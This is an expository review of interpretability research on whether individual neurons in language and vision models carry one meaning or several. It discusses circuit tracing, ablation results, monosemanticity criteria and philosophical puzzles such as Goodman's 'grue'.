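Their opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It adds "John" when the prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John the Evangelist. Sorting these inputs by topic would put password software and the New Testament in separate groups. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes the vector −w, and a researcher who interpreted w itself would have the wrong sign.

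The John neuron resembles Hinton and colleagues' word-set units, which grouped words by spelling rather than meaning, although it groups contexts by what comes next. The two men have little in common apart from their name, but the name is what the model has to predict at that point. If the model went on to write about one of them, other parts of the stream would have to represent the difference between them.

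Inputs that look unrelated produce the same output from this neuron. This supports a claim shared by the non-human and missed-meaning views, that a network can group inputs differently from how an observer would. The example favours the missed-meaning view because one word describes the grouping. It is hard to apply to 4e:55, which is in the middle of an image classifier and doesn't predict a next word.

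They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it less likely that a single output serves two purposes without help from other neurons, by meaning "cat" to one layer and "car" to the next. It doesn't rule out the cat and car example, where both units read n in the same way and the fur and metal neurons distinguish cats from cars.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact doesn't seem to be spread over an arbitrary set of mixed neurons, even though it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get it wrong. By contrast, the three neurons that together picked out "social security" in Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' earlier study each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Facts therefore look more like the living female soccer player,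 whom a network can represent with one neuron for each attribute. Compound words could still have a compressed code, since they are a different kind of information and the evidence for compression came mainly from early layers.

In their second article, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. The neurons' output vectors steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Steering means adding a vector to the stream in a context the researcher chooses, so success suggests that the vector has a fairly stable effect. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to select these neurons for what made them fire and what they contributed, so the results show that useful neurons exist but don't show that most neurons are like them.

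### Whether "at once" tests superposition

The 1% figure is consistent with superposition, which predicts that unrelated features will seldom be active together. Suppose a neuron serves two independent features, each active on 2% of tokens. At least one is active on 3.96% of tokens and both on 0.04%, so both are active in about 1% of the cases where either is. If each is active on 0.1% of tokens, the share falls to about 0.05%. A neuron that mixed two features could therefore have a very low rate of simultaneous activity, so counting how often both inputs were present wouldn't test the theory.

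Shone and Dunlap's result is more informative because they measured the neuron's contribution to the stream. A neuron has only one output vector, so a mixed neuron with the vector w = cat + car adds both directions every time it fires, even if the input contains only a cat. Other neurons then have to cancel the car direction. The mixed neuron in the absolute-value network likewise sent signals to both outputs whichever feature was active. If most neurons in language models had output vectors like this, the rate of two unrelated concepts at once should be far above 1%.

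So the finding counts against one form of superposition, in which a neuron writes a few unrelated concepts with comparable strength. It could still be consistent with other forms. A neuron might combine unrelated inputs and write a single concept, as the John neuron does, while other neurons correct the cases where that concept is wrong. Or w might overlap weakly with hundreds of feature directions, none of which stands out until several neurons fire together. A readout of one such neuron might show no clear concept, or only the strongest, so the neuron would not be counted as writing two unrelated concepts.

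The sign of a neuron's activation also matters here. A neuron that activated positively for French cooking and negatively for tax law would have two unrelated functions but would never perform both at once.

Another limitation is that the low rate provides almost no evidence about non-human features, because the J-lens finds concepts that a model could put into words. If part of a neuron's output had no verbal counterpart, the lens might return only the part that did, and the neuron would seem to contribute one ordinary concept. The low rate is still good evidence that neurons rarely add two unrelated nameable concepts in the sampled cases.

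### Tracing a neuron's circuits

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), including Cammarata, took a different approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to the October essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model. They describe a neuron by its computational functions and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. This partly answers the complaint that the essay was too generous in judging what belongs together.

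Their method traces, for particular firings of a neuron, which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. These connections form a subcircuit. The method then clusters the subcircuits into modes, which are groups of firings with similar functions. For example, neuron n might have a cat mode, in which neurons for fur and whiskers activate it and neurons for pets use its output, and a car mode, in which neurons for metal activate it and neurons for roads use its output.

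They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the others. Neurons with several causal modes had only a few, and the researchers' methods could make sense of them. The earlier audit of Qwen3-32B sorted neuron poles by whether they had one main job. This result points the same way but relies less on whether a person can see a connection between texts.

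One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. The two are easy to connect, since tornadoes are common on Colorado's eastern plains and the words share an ending. Because such connections are easy to find, there is reason to judge by circuits rather than associations. If the same earlier neurons drive the neuron in both cases and the same later neurons use its output, the network treats the two alike, however tenuous the link seems. Otherwise, a plausible connection is not enough to count them as one feature.

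The number of modes isn't necessarily the number of features. The two firings of the John neuron presumably have different causes, one in text about computing and the other in text about the Bible, but they have the same effect. Clustering them by cause would give two modes, while clustering them by effect would give one. The effects matter more for whether the network uses the responses separately.

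Tigges and colleagues found that when a neuron has several functions, its interactions with other parts of the network distinguish them. They traced two circuits in which the model disambiguates a neuron's different meanings. A single activation can't indicate which meaning applies, so the neurons active alongside it have to, as fur and metal did in the cat and car example. The mixture view predicts this. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and they summarize the evidence as showing that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions.

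That claim is weaker than the one in the October essay's title, but better supported. It allows for compressed mixtures in a minority of neurons. It also allows for non-human features, because a neuron could have a single mode that has a consistent effect but no good name. Tigges and colleagues often found concise descriptions when they looked for them, so such neurons are less likely to be typical.

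Tracing subcircuits addresses Neel Nanda's concern about unexpected combinations of neurons better than reading top examples does, because its descriptions include the neighbouring neurons. But it can find only combinations that occur in the texts studied, so it may miss rare ones, and the Tornado mode shows that a real function can be rare.

### Random directions as a comparison

Any object may look orderly if a researcher clusters its behaviour and describes the clusters. Tigges and colleagues therefore used random directions as baselines. A random direction adds up the activations of many neurons, using arbitrary weights. Like a neuron, it has a value on every input, but it isn't a unit of the network. Running the same analysis on random directions shows how much of the apparent order comes from the analysis itself, as the untrained networks did for sparse autoencoders.

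The comparison with random directions is necessary because Szegedy and colleagues had found no advantage for neurons over random combinations. However, a neuron can do much better than a random direction and still be a mixture. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model with ten features and five neurons, each neuron responded to four features. Almost any random direction over the five neurons would respond to all ten, so the neurons would look much more selective even though every one of them is polysemantic.

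Neurons do better than random directions, which shows that they are a natural set of axes for describing the network. But superposition theory also predicts this when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A harder control would be the sum of two neurons with unrelated functions. Finding two modes for such a sum but one for a typical neuron would be good evidence that the single-mode result isn't an artifact of the clustering.

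### How much the weak activations matter

Judging neurons by their strongest firings could hide mixtures, so it matters whether the model depends on the weaker ones. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert layers on each pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that neurons exert most of their downstream influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

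The result makes it more reasonable to describe a neuron by what makes it fire strongly. If the Titanic neuron's weak responses to steam engines barely affect the output, a description can omit them with little harm. But the average loss can miss a lot, as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders.

The result doesn't count against superposition. In the pentagon model, weak signals were mostly interference, and a negative bias removed them, so removing weak activations from a compressed network might do little damage. The result also doesn't show that the remaining strong activations have one meaning, because a neuron can respond strongly to two unrelated things. The strongest inputs for neuron 4e:55 included both cat faces and car fronts.

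The figure of 92.2% also depends on which neurons are counted. The rule kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but it kept all the neurons in a shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reports that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. It also tests 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, the largest needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%) but many more per token (about 286,000 against 14,000).

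So larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction, but a complete account of one prediction would involve more neurons. This matters for interpreting a whole network, but not for the dispute about a single neuron, which could have one function even if the network needs 286,000 neurons at a time.

### Descriptions that predict and replace a neuron

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text would rarely contain anything close to the concept, so a description that was too broad would often pass.

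Simulation is a more demanding test. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. If ablating the neuron raises the loss, a good simulation should bring it back down. In the high-activation range, simulations reversed 73% of the increase that could be reversed.

This score depends on whether the predictions work inside the model, unlike the scores in the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL. A description's score would drop only a little if it missed an unimportant response, but more if it missed one that later layers use. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that only lists past examples.

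These results strongly support the claim that neurons have usable short descriptions, but they don't show that each description names one thing. "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" might predict a neuron very well, just as "cat or car" might predict 4e:55 quite well. The results do count against the non-human view, since unnamed properties could account for at most the remaining 27% in that test, and some of that must come from errors in the simulation.

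### Circuits that need no dictionary

If concepts are spread over many mixed neurons, it should take far fewer dictionary latents than neurons to describe how a model does a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing circuits of neurons with circuits of sparse-autoencoder latents. A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task.

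Arora and colleagues' main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars", it should prefer the reverse. The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They chose a circuit by estimating how much each unit contributes to m and taking the highest-ranked units. They did this with 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

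A circuit should be sufficient and necessary. To check the first, they ablated every unit outside it by setting each to its average activation, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. To check the second, they ablated the circuit and used the resulting m in place of the m with only the circuit, which gives what they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 with nothing, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.7 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or about 0.94, and completeness is 0.2/3.5, or about 0.06.

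They used averages because setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, and that unusual state might itself cause the damage. The same concern applies to every ablation of a supposed mixture. If a neuron normally has an activation of 1 and other neurons compensate for it, zeroing it leaves their compensation in place, which introduces a separate error.

The circuits needed about 200 neurons to be almost perfectly faithful and complete, which made them about as sparse as the best circuits made of latents. This counts the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. Earlier comparisons had often used the output of a whole layer, after it has combined its neurons' vectors, where the individual axes have no special status. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a more accurate way of estimating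 each unit's contribution, closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents. It replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the particular input, but the final tests used the original model.

Arora and colleagues then studied a task that requires an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, including the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons.

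The study removes an important argument for dictionaries. Researchers had inferred that neurons were the wrong units because neuron circuits were large, but much of that size came from measuring at the wrong place. This supports both the missed-meaning view and the sceptical view of dictionary learning. The latents may have been readable without being any closer than neurons to the parts the network uses.

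Each neuron in the circuit may still have more than one function. A neuron that mixed plural subjects with chess openings would appear in the agreement circuit as a useful plural detector, because none of the test sentences mentions chess. Ablating it there would reveal only one of its functions. The equal size of the neuron and latent circuits is also ambiguous evidence, since sparse autoencoders have faults such as absorption, and a better dictionary might produce smaller circuits than either. And 200 neurons is a lot for a choice between singular and plural. They might be clean neurons that each respond to a different cue, or mixed neurons that each carry a little of the same signal. To find out which, a researcher would have to test the same 200 neurons on other tasks and see whether their effects there were related to grammatical number.

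## What should count as one feature?

Even with a complete record of what a neuron does, researchers could disagree about how many things it does, and their counts already differ several-fold. *NeuronScope* counted the separate meanings in the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Shone and Dunlap, who took their John neuron from the chat version of the same Llama model, found that neurons almost never contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Both results can be right, because *NeuronScope* counted kinds of input and Shone and Dunlap looked at output.

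The *NeuronScope* count may be too high, even as a count of input conditions. One AI agent writes an explanation that keeps every plausible cue, a second splits it into separate conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A neuron might get one group for "contextual causation" and another for "prepositional usage", but no step checks whether the network processes the two differently.

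### Five criteria and the John neuron

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language, it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or nobody can split it into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the John neuron adds "John" in text about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or John the Evangelist.

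Its inputs are coherent if one sorts them by the word that comes next, but not if one sorts them by topic, since password software has nothing to do with the New Testament.

The neuron is a poor detector of either John because it also fires for the other. It may reliably detect places where "John" is about to appear. To establish that, someone would have to count the places where it should have fired but didn't, and a list of its strongest examples doesn't include those.

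"Adds the word John" is a short description, but of the neuron's output rather than its inputs.

The neuron has a single causal role if later layers use its contribution in the same way in both cases. A fixed output vector isn't enough, because every neuron in this kind of model has one.

Whether the neuron is indivisible depends on what one wants to explain. Splitting its firings into a software case and a Bible case helps explain which earlier neurons activate it, but not why the model predicts "John".

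*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that such criteria play three roles. Some are inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to one variable that causally affects what the model computes, and breaking the unit down further must not give a better explanation at the chosen level of detail. Coherent inputs and reliable detection seem to be evidence, while a short description seems to make a unit easier to understand. The John neuron would then probably count as monosemantic for explaining next-word predictions, although its inputs look like a mixture.

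Whether a neuron counts as one feature can depend on the level of detail. A neuron for all kinds of car counts as one feature in an explanation of how a network tells cars from dogs, but it is too coarse to explain how the network tells vans from saloons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise defines monosemanticity for the latents of sparse autoencoders relative to a set of concepts at a stated granularity. A claim that some percentage of neurons have one meaning is incomplete without the set of concepts and its granularity.

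### "Cat face or car front" as one word

The demand for a short description runs into a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the 1950s. Goodman defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two claims imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

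"Grue" seems artificial because its definition combines two colours and a date. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

The same move works on neuron 4e:55. If "cax" means "cat face or car front", then one word covers inputs that English can only describe with an "or". In a language that contains "cax", "cat face" becomes the compound term "furry cax", and "car front" becomes "metal cax". Likewise, the made-up cat and car units in the previous section each combined one shared neuron with fur or metal.

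So a long description in English doesn't show that a neuron detects several things. But anyone can coin a word like "cax" for any two inputs, so a defender of non-human features can't show that a neuron detects one thing just by naming the combination.

One way to limit the trick is to count the words in the definition. "Cat face or car front" is five words. Defining "cax" takes six, the new word plus those five, and each use adds one more. The new word makes a text longer if it is used once (seven words instead of five) and shorter if it is used twice (eight instead of ten). By analogy, "cax" is worth including in a description of a network if many later units use the cat-or-car signal directly. If each of them first has to separate cats from cars, the word saves little.

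Another reply is that some properties are more natural than others. The philosopher David Lewis argued that things which share a natural property resemble one another. Two green emeralds share a colour, whereas a green emerald and a blue one may both be grue without sharing a colour. Two V-shaped outlines have similar geometry, which a program could measure without using any English words. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compared the V-shape neuron to "kiki" and "bouba". Speakers of many languages match these nonsense words to spiky and rounded shapes, so people can evidently draw that distinction without a shared word for it.

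It is hard to decide what counts as one feature because things resemble one another in many ways. The John neuron's inputs, for example, share only the word that follows them. In an image classifier, the relevant similarities may be ones that earlier layers can detect with little computation, and people may not notice them.

Goodman's own answer was that people have often used "green" to make predictions about new cases, and nobody has used "grue" that way. Taken literally, this would favour human words over any unfamiliar property a network had learned, but the emphasis on new cases is useful. If a neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to any V, including ones nobody had in mind when they proposed that description. A list such as "cats and cars" predicts responses only to the items on it, and finding that the neuron responds to another hundred cats is no reason to expect it to respond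 to cars.

The last reply is to count features by what the network does with the signal. A fire alarm rings when there is smoke or when someone pulls a handle. Smoke and handles have almost nothing in common, but everyone in the building reacts to the bell in the same way, so the alarm is a single variable in terms of its effects. This reply requires no vocabulary and fits the two defining criteria best. However, it counts some plain disjunctions as single features, which is hard to accept for anyone who expects a feature's inputs to resemble one another.

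### Testing the V-shape against the list

"V-shaped contour" and "cat face, car front" both fit the photographs that made neuron 4e:55 famous. A test needs pictures that fit only one of these descriptions, such as a round-faced cat with its ears out of view, a boxy car seen head-on, and a bare V. Folded paper or the corner of a table would be a better bare V than a line drawing, because a neuron trained on photographs might not respond to a drawing even if it detects V-shaped contours.

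Suppose a researcher shows the network 100 pictures of each kind and counts how many raise the neuron's activation above a fixed cut-off. The last three columns of the table give invented percentages for three possible outcomes.

| Picture | Contour predicts | List predicts | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | fires | fires | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Car front at an angle | fires | fires | 94 | 95 | 93 |
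| Round-faced cat | silent | fires | 6 | 90 | 35 |
| Boxy car, head-on | silent | fires | 4 | 88 | 30 |
| Bare V | fires | silent | 91 | 5 | 55 |
| Plain circle | silent | silent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The descriptions disagree on 300 pictures. The contour is right about 281 of them in outcome A, 27 in outcome B and 190 in outcome C, and the list is right about the rest. The first two rows, which resemble the neuron's best-known images, don't help us choose between the descriptions.

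Outcome A favours one feature, the V-shape. Outcome B favours a mixture of cats and cars, but it would rule out only the V-shape, and the neuron might detect something else that cats and cars share. For example, a car seen head-on has two headlights above a grille, much as a cat has two eyes above a mouth. A neuron that detected this arrangement would produce outcome B without being a mixture, and the researcher would need new pictures, such as cats in profile, to test for this.

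Outcome C suggests a graded case, but the researcher would need more than the percentages to confirm it. Every round-faced cat might excite the neuron moderately, with about a third passing the cut-off. In that case both the shape and the animal contribute, and reporting how much each adds is more informative than deciding whether the neuron has one meaning or two. Alternatively, a third of the cats might excite it strongly because there is a V elsewhere in the picture, such as a pair of crossed paws, while the others have no effect. That would be outcome A with badly sorted pictures. According to Head Topics, the October revision of Cammarata's essay keeps cats and cars in the description alongside the V they share, so outcome C would not be surprising.

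The neuron might also fire only for pictures that are V-shaped and contain a cat or a car. Mu and Andreas (2020), whose examples *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reproduces, allowed for such cases. They distinguished neurons in vision models that fire on related concepts, on conjunctions or other simple logical combinations, and on seemingly unrelated concepts. But "cat face or car front" is also a simple logical combination, so the last two groups overlap unless "or" is ruled out or someone judges which concepts are related.

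The picture test covers only the neuron's inputs. If the test gave outcome B but later layers used every firing the same way, 4e:55 would resemble the fire alarm. If it gave outcome A but some later units used the neuron to detect cats and others to detect cars, the V-shape would be one feature that helps detect several concepts.

### Where firing begins

As with the Titanic neuron, the cut-off in such a test can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for cats and cars with a V shape, 5 for a bare V, and 2 for round-faced cats and boxy cars. With a cut-off of 4, it counts as a V-shape neuron. A cut-off of 1 adds the round-faced cats and boxy cars, while a cut-off of 6 excludes the bare V.

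The share of neurons counted as having one meaning also depends on the activation threshold, because weaker activations include more loosely related inputs. In a hypothetical sample of 100 neurons, the second-strongest kind of input reaches less than a tenth of the maximum activation in 30 neurons, between a tenth and a half in 50, and more than half in 20. A researcher who ignored activations below half the maximum would report that 80% of the neurons have one meaning, while one who counted everything above a tenth would report 30%.

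Even a threshold of half the maximum activation can shift, because a single odd input can raise the maximum. If a neuron reaches 8 for cats and 5 for cars, both are above the threshold of 4. If one unusual image then produces an activation of 12, the threshold rises to 6 and the cars no longer count. Zhang and Wang make a similar objection to tests that sort activations into bins scaled to the maximum.

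One can also ask what causes the weak firings, which avoids relying on a cut-off. *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of the curve neurons in InceptionV1, reported that edges and angles activate them weakly, but treated this as a natural extension of how the network detects curves. A straight edge matches part of what a curve detector looks for. By this standard, even a faint response is a second meaning if it comes from a separate set of weights, but not if it comes from the same mechanism as the strong ones. The study also sorted images by how strongly they activated the neurons, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

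Rare functions are easy to miss. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires for mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Someone proposes the description "Socrates". A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. If it contains neither, a judge who predicts that the latent will never fire is right every time, and the incomplete description gets a perfect score.

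Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them by activation. They checked this method on 80 artificial latents, comparing a correct description of each with one that swapped the high and medium cases. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents. On tests of only whether the latent fired, it scored higher for at most 22, because both descriptions predict firing on the same texts.

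They also found that the way one averages over units matters. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the others (guessing would give about 17%). The gap is small, but a count that treats every unit equally can make a model look slightly more readable than its most active parts are.

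### Different meanings at different strengths

Activation strength might be useful for counting features. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose that one neuron can hold several concepts at different levels of activation. For each concept, they take the neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ, and assign the concept the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. If μ is 3, σ is 0.5 and τ is 2, the range runs from 2 to 4.

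Researchers looked at how news stories in four categories activated particular neurons in a Llama model with three billion parameters. Near the middle of its activation range for science and technology, neuron 1525 responded to stories about microchips. Near the top of the range, the technology stories had a business side, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Near the bottom, they touched on sport and world news, including one about genetically altered marathon racers. Altering activations only within a concept's range did less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. The difference was up to 25 percentage points, and up to 14 on Llama.

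If later layers respond to these ranges separately, a neuron could have several meanings and keep them apart without help from other neurons. But a simpler explanation of the results is that neuron 1525 may track one quantity that tends to be higher in business stories than in sports stories. Similarly, a thermometer gives mostly low readings in Norway and mostly high ones in Egypt, with little overlap, but it measures temperature in both. Changing only the readings typical of Egypt would also leave most of Norway's unchanged. Finding later units that respond only to the middle of the neuron's range would be evidence for separate meanings.

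Haider and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the top 30% by activation for more than one category, which is a very broad standard. In GPT-2, the top neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with 30% for two random selections. A neuron that responded only to films could easily be in both groups and so count as polysemantic. Their "neurons" are entries in the residual stream, so the results may not apply to neurons like 4e:55.

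### One thing in a natural vocabulary, or one thing in ours?

Much of this dispute conflates two questions. One is whether a unit detects one thing in our vocabulary, and the other is whether it detects one thing in any natural vocabulary, meaning one whose terms pick out real similarities or groupings that the network uses. The answers can differ in either direction. For example, diamond and pencil lead have separate names although both are carbon, while the everyday word "jade" covers two different minerals.

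*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) argues that much work on sparse autoencoders assumes the two answers will match. It calls this the "monosemanticity assumption", meaning that each unit stands for something people can interpret in isolation. The two defining criteria in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* don't require a unit to be interpretable. Under those criteria, a property with no human name would be monosemantic if it were a single causal variable that nobody could usefully decompose, even if people couldn't interpret it.

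The four readings of 4e:55 are easier to compare if we ask separately whether the neuron detects one thing in a natural vocabulary and whether it detects one thing in ours. On the non-human view, it detects one thing in a natural vocabulary but not in ours. On the missed-meaning view, it detects one thing in both. On the mixture view, it detects several things in both, and the units that each detect one thing are directions across many neurons. Sceptics of dictionary learning warn that finding readable latents settles only the question about our vocabulary.

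Cammarata and Nanda also seem to disagree partly because they emphasise different questions. Cammarata wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". That is true if the word means that people can't see a connection between a neuron's responses, but false if it means that the network uses those responses separately, which doesn't depend on the observer. Both could therefore be right when Nanda says that some of Cammarata's single-meaning neurons still look polysemantic and Cammarata replies that their meanings are similar from the network's point of view.

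*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) offers some evidence that different answers identify different features. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, dictionaries with more stable units also tended to have more monosemantic ones (correlation 0.71). In another comparison, however, combinations of units matched human categories of meaning much better than the best single unit did, in all three models. Part of that advantage arises because a search over combinations has more chances to find a good fit. But we would also expect an advantage if many of our words correspond to several of a network's units.
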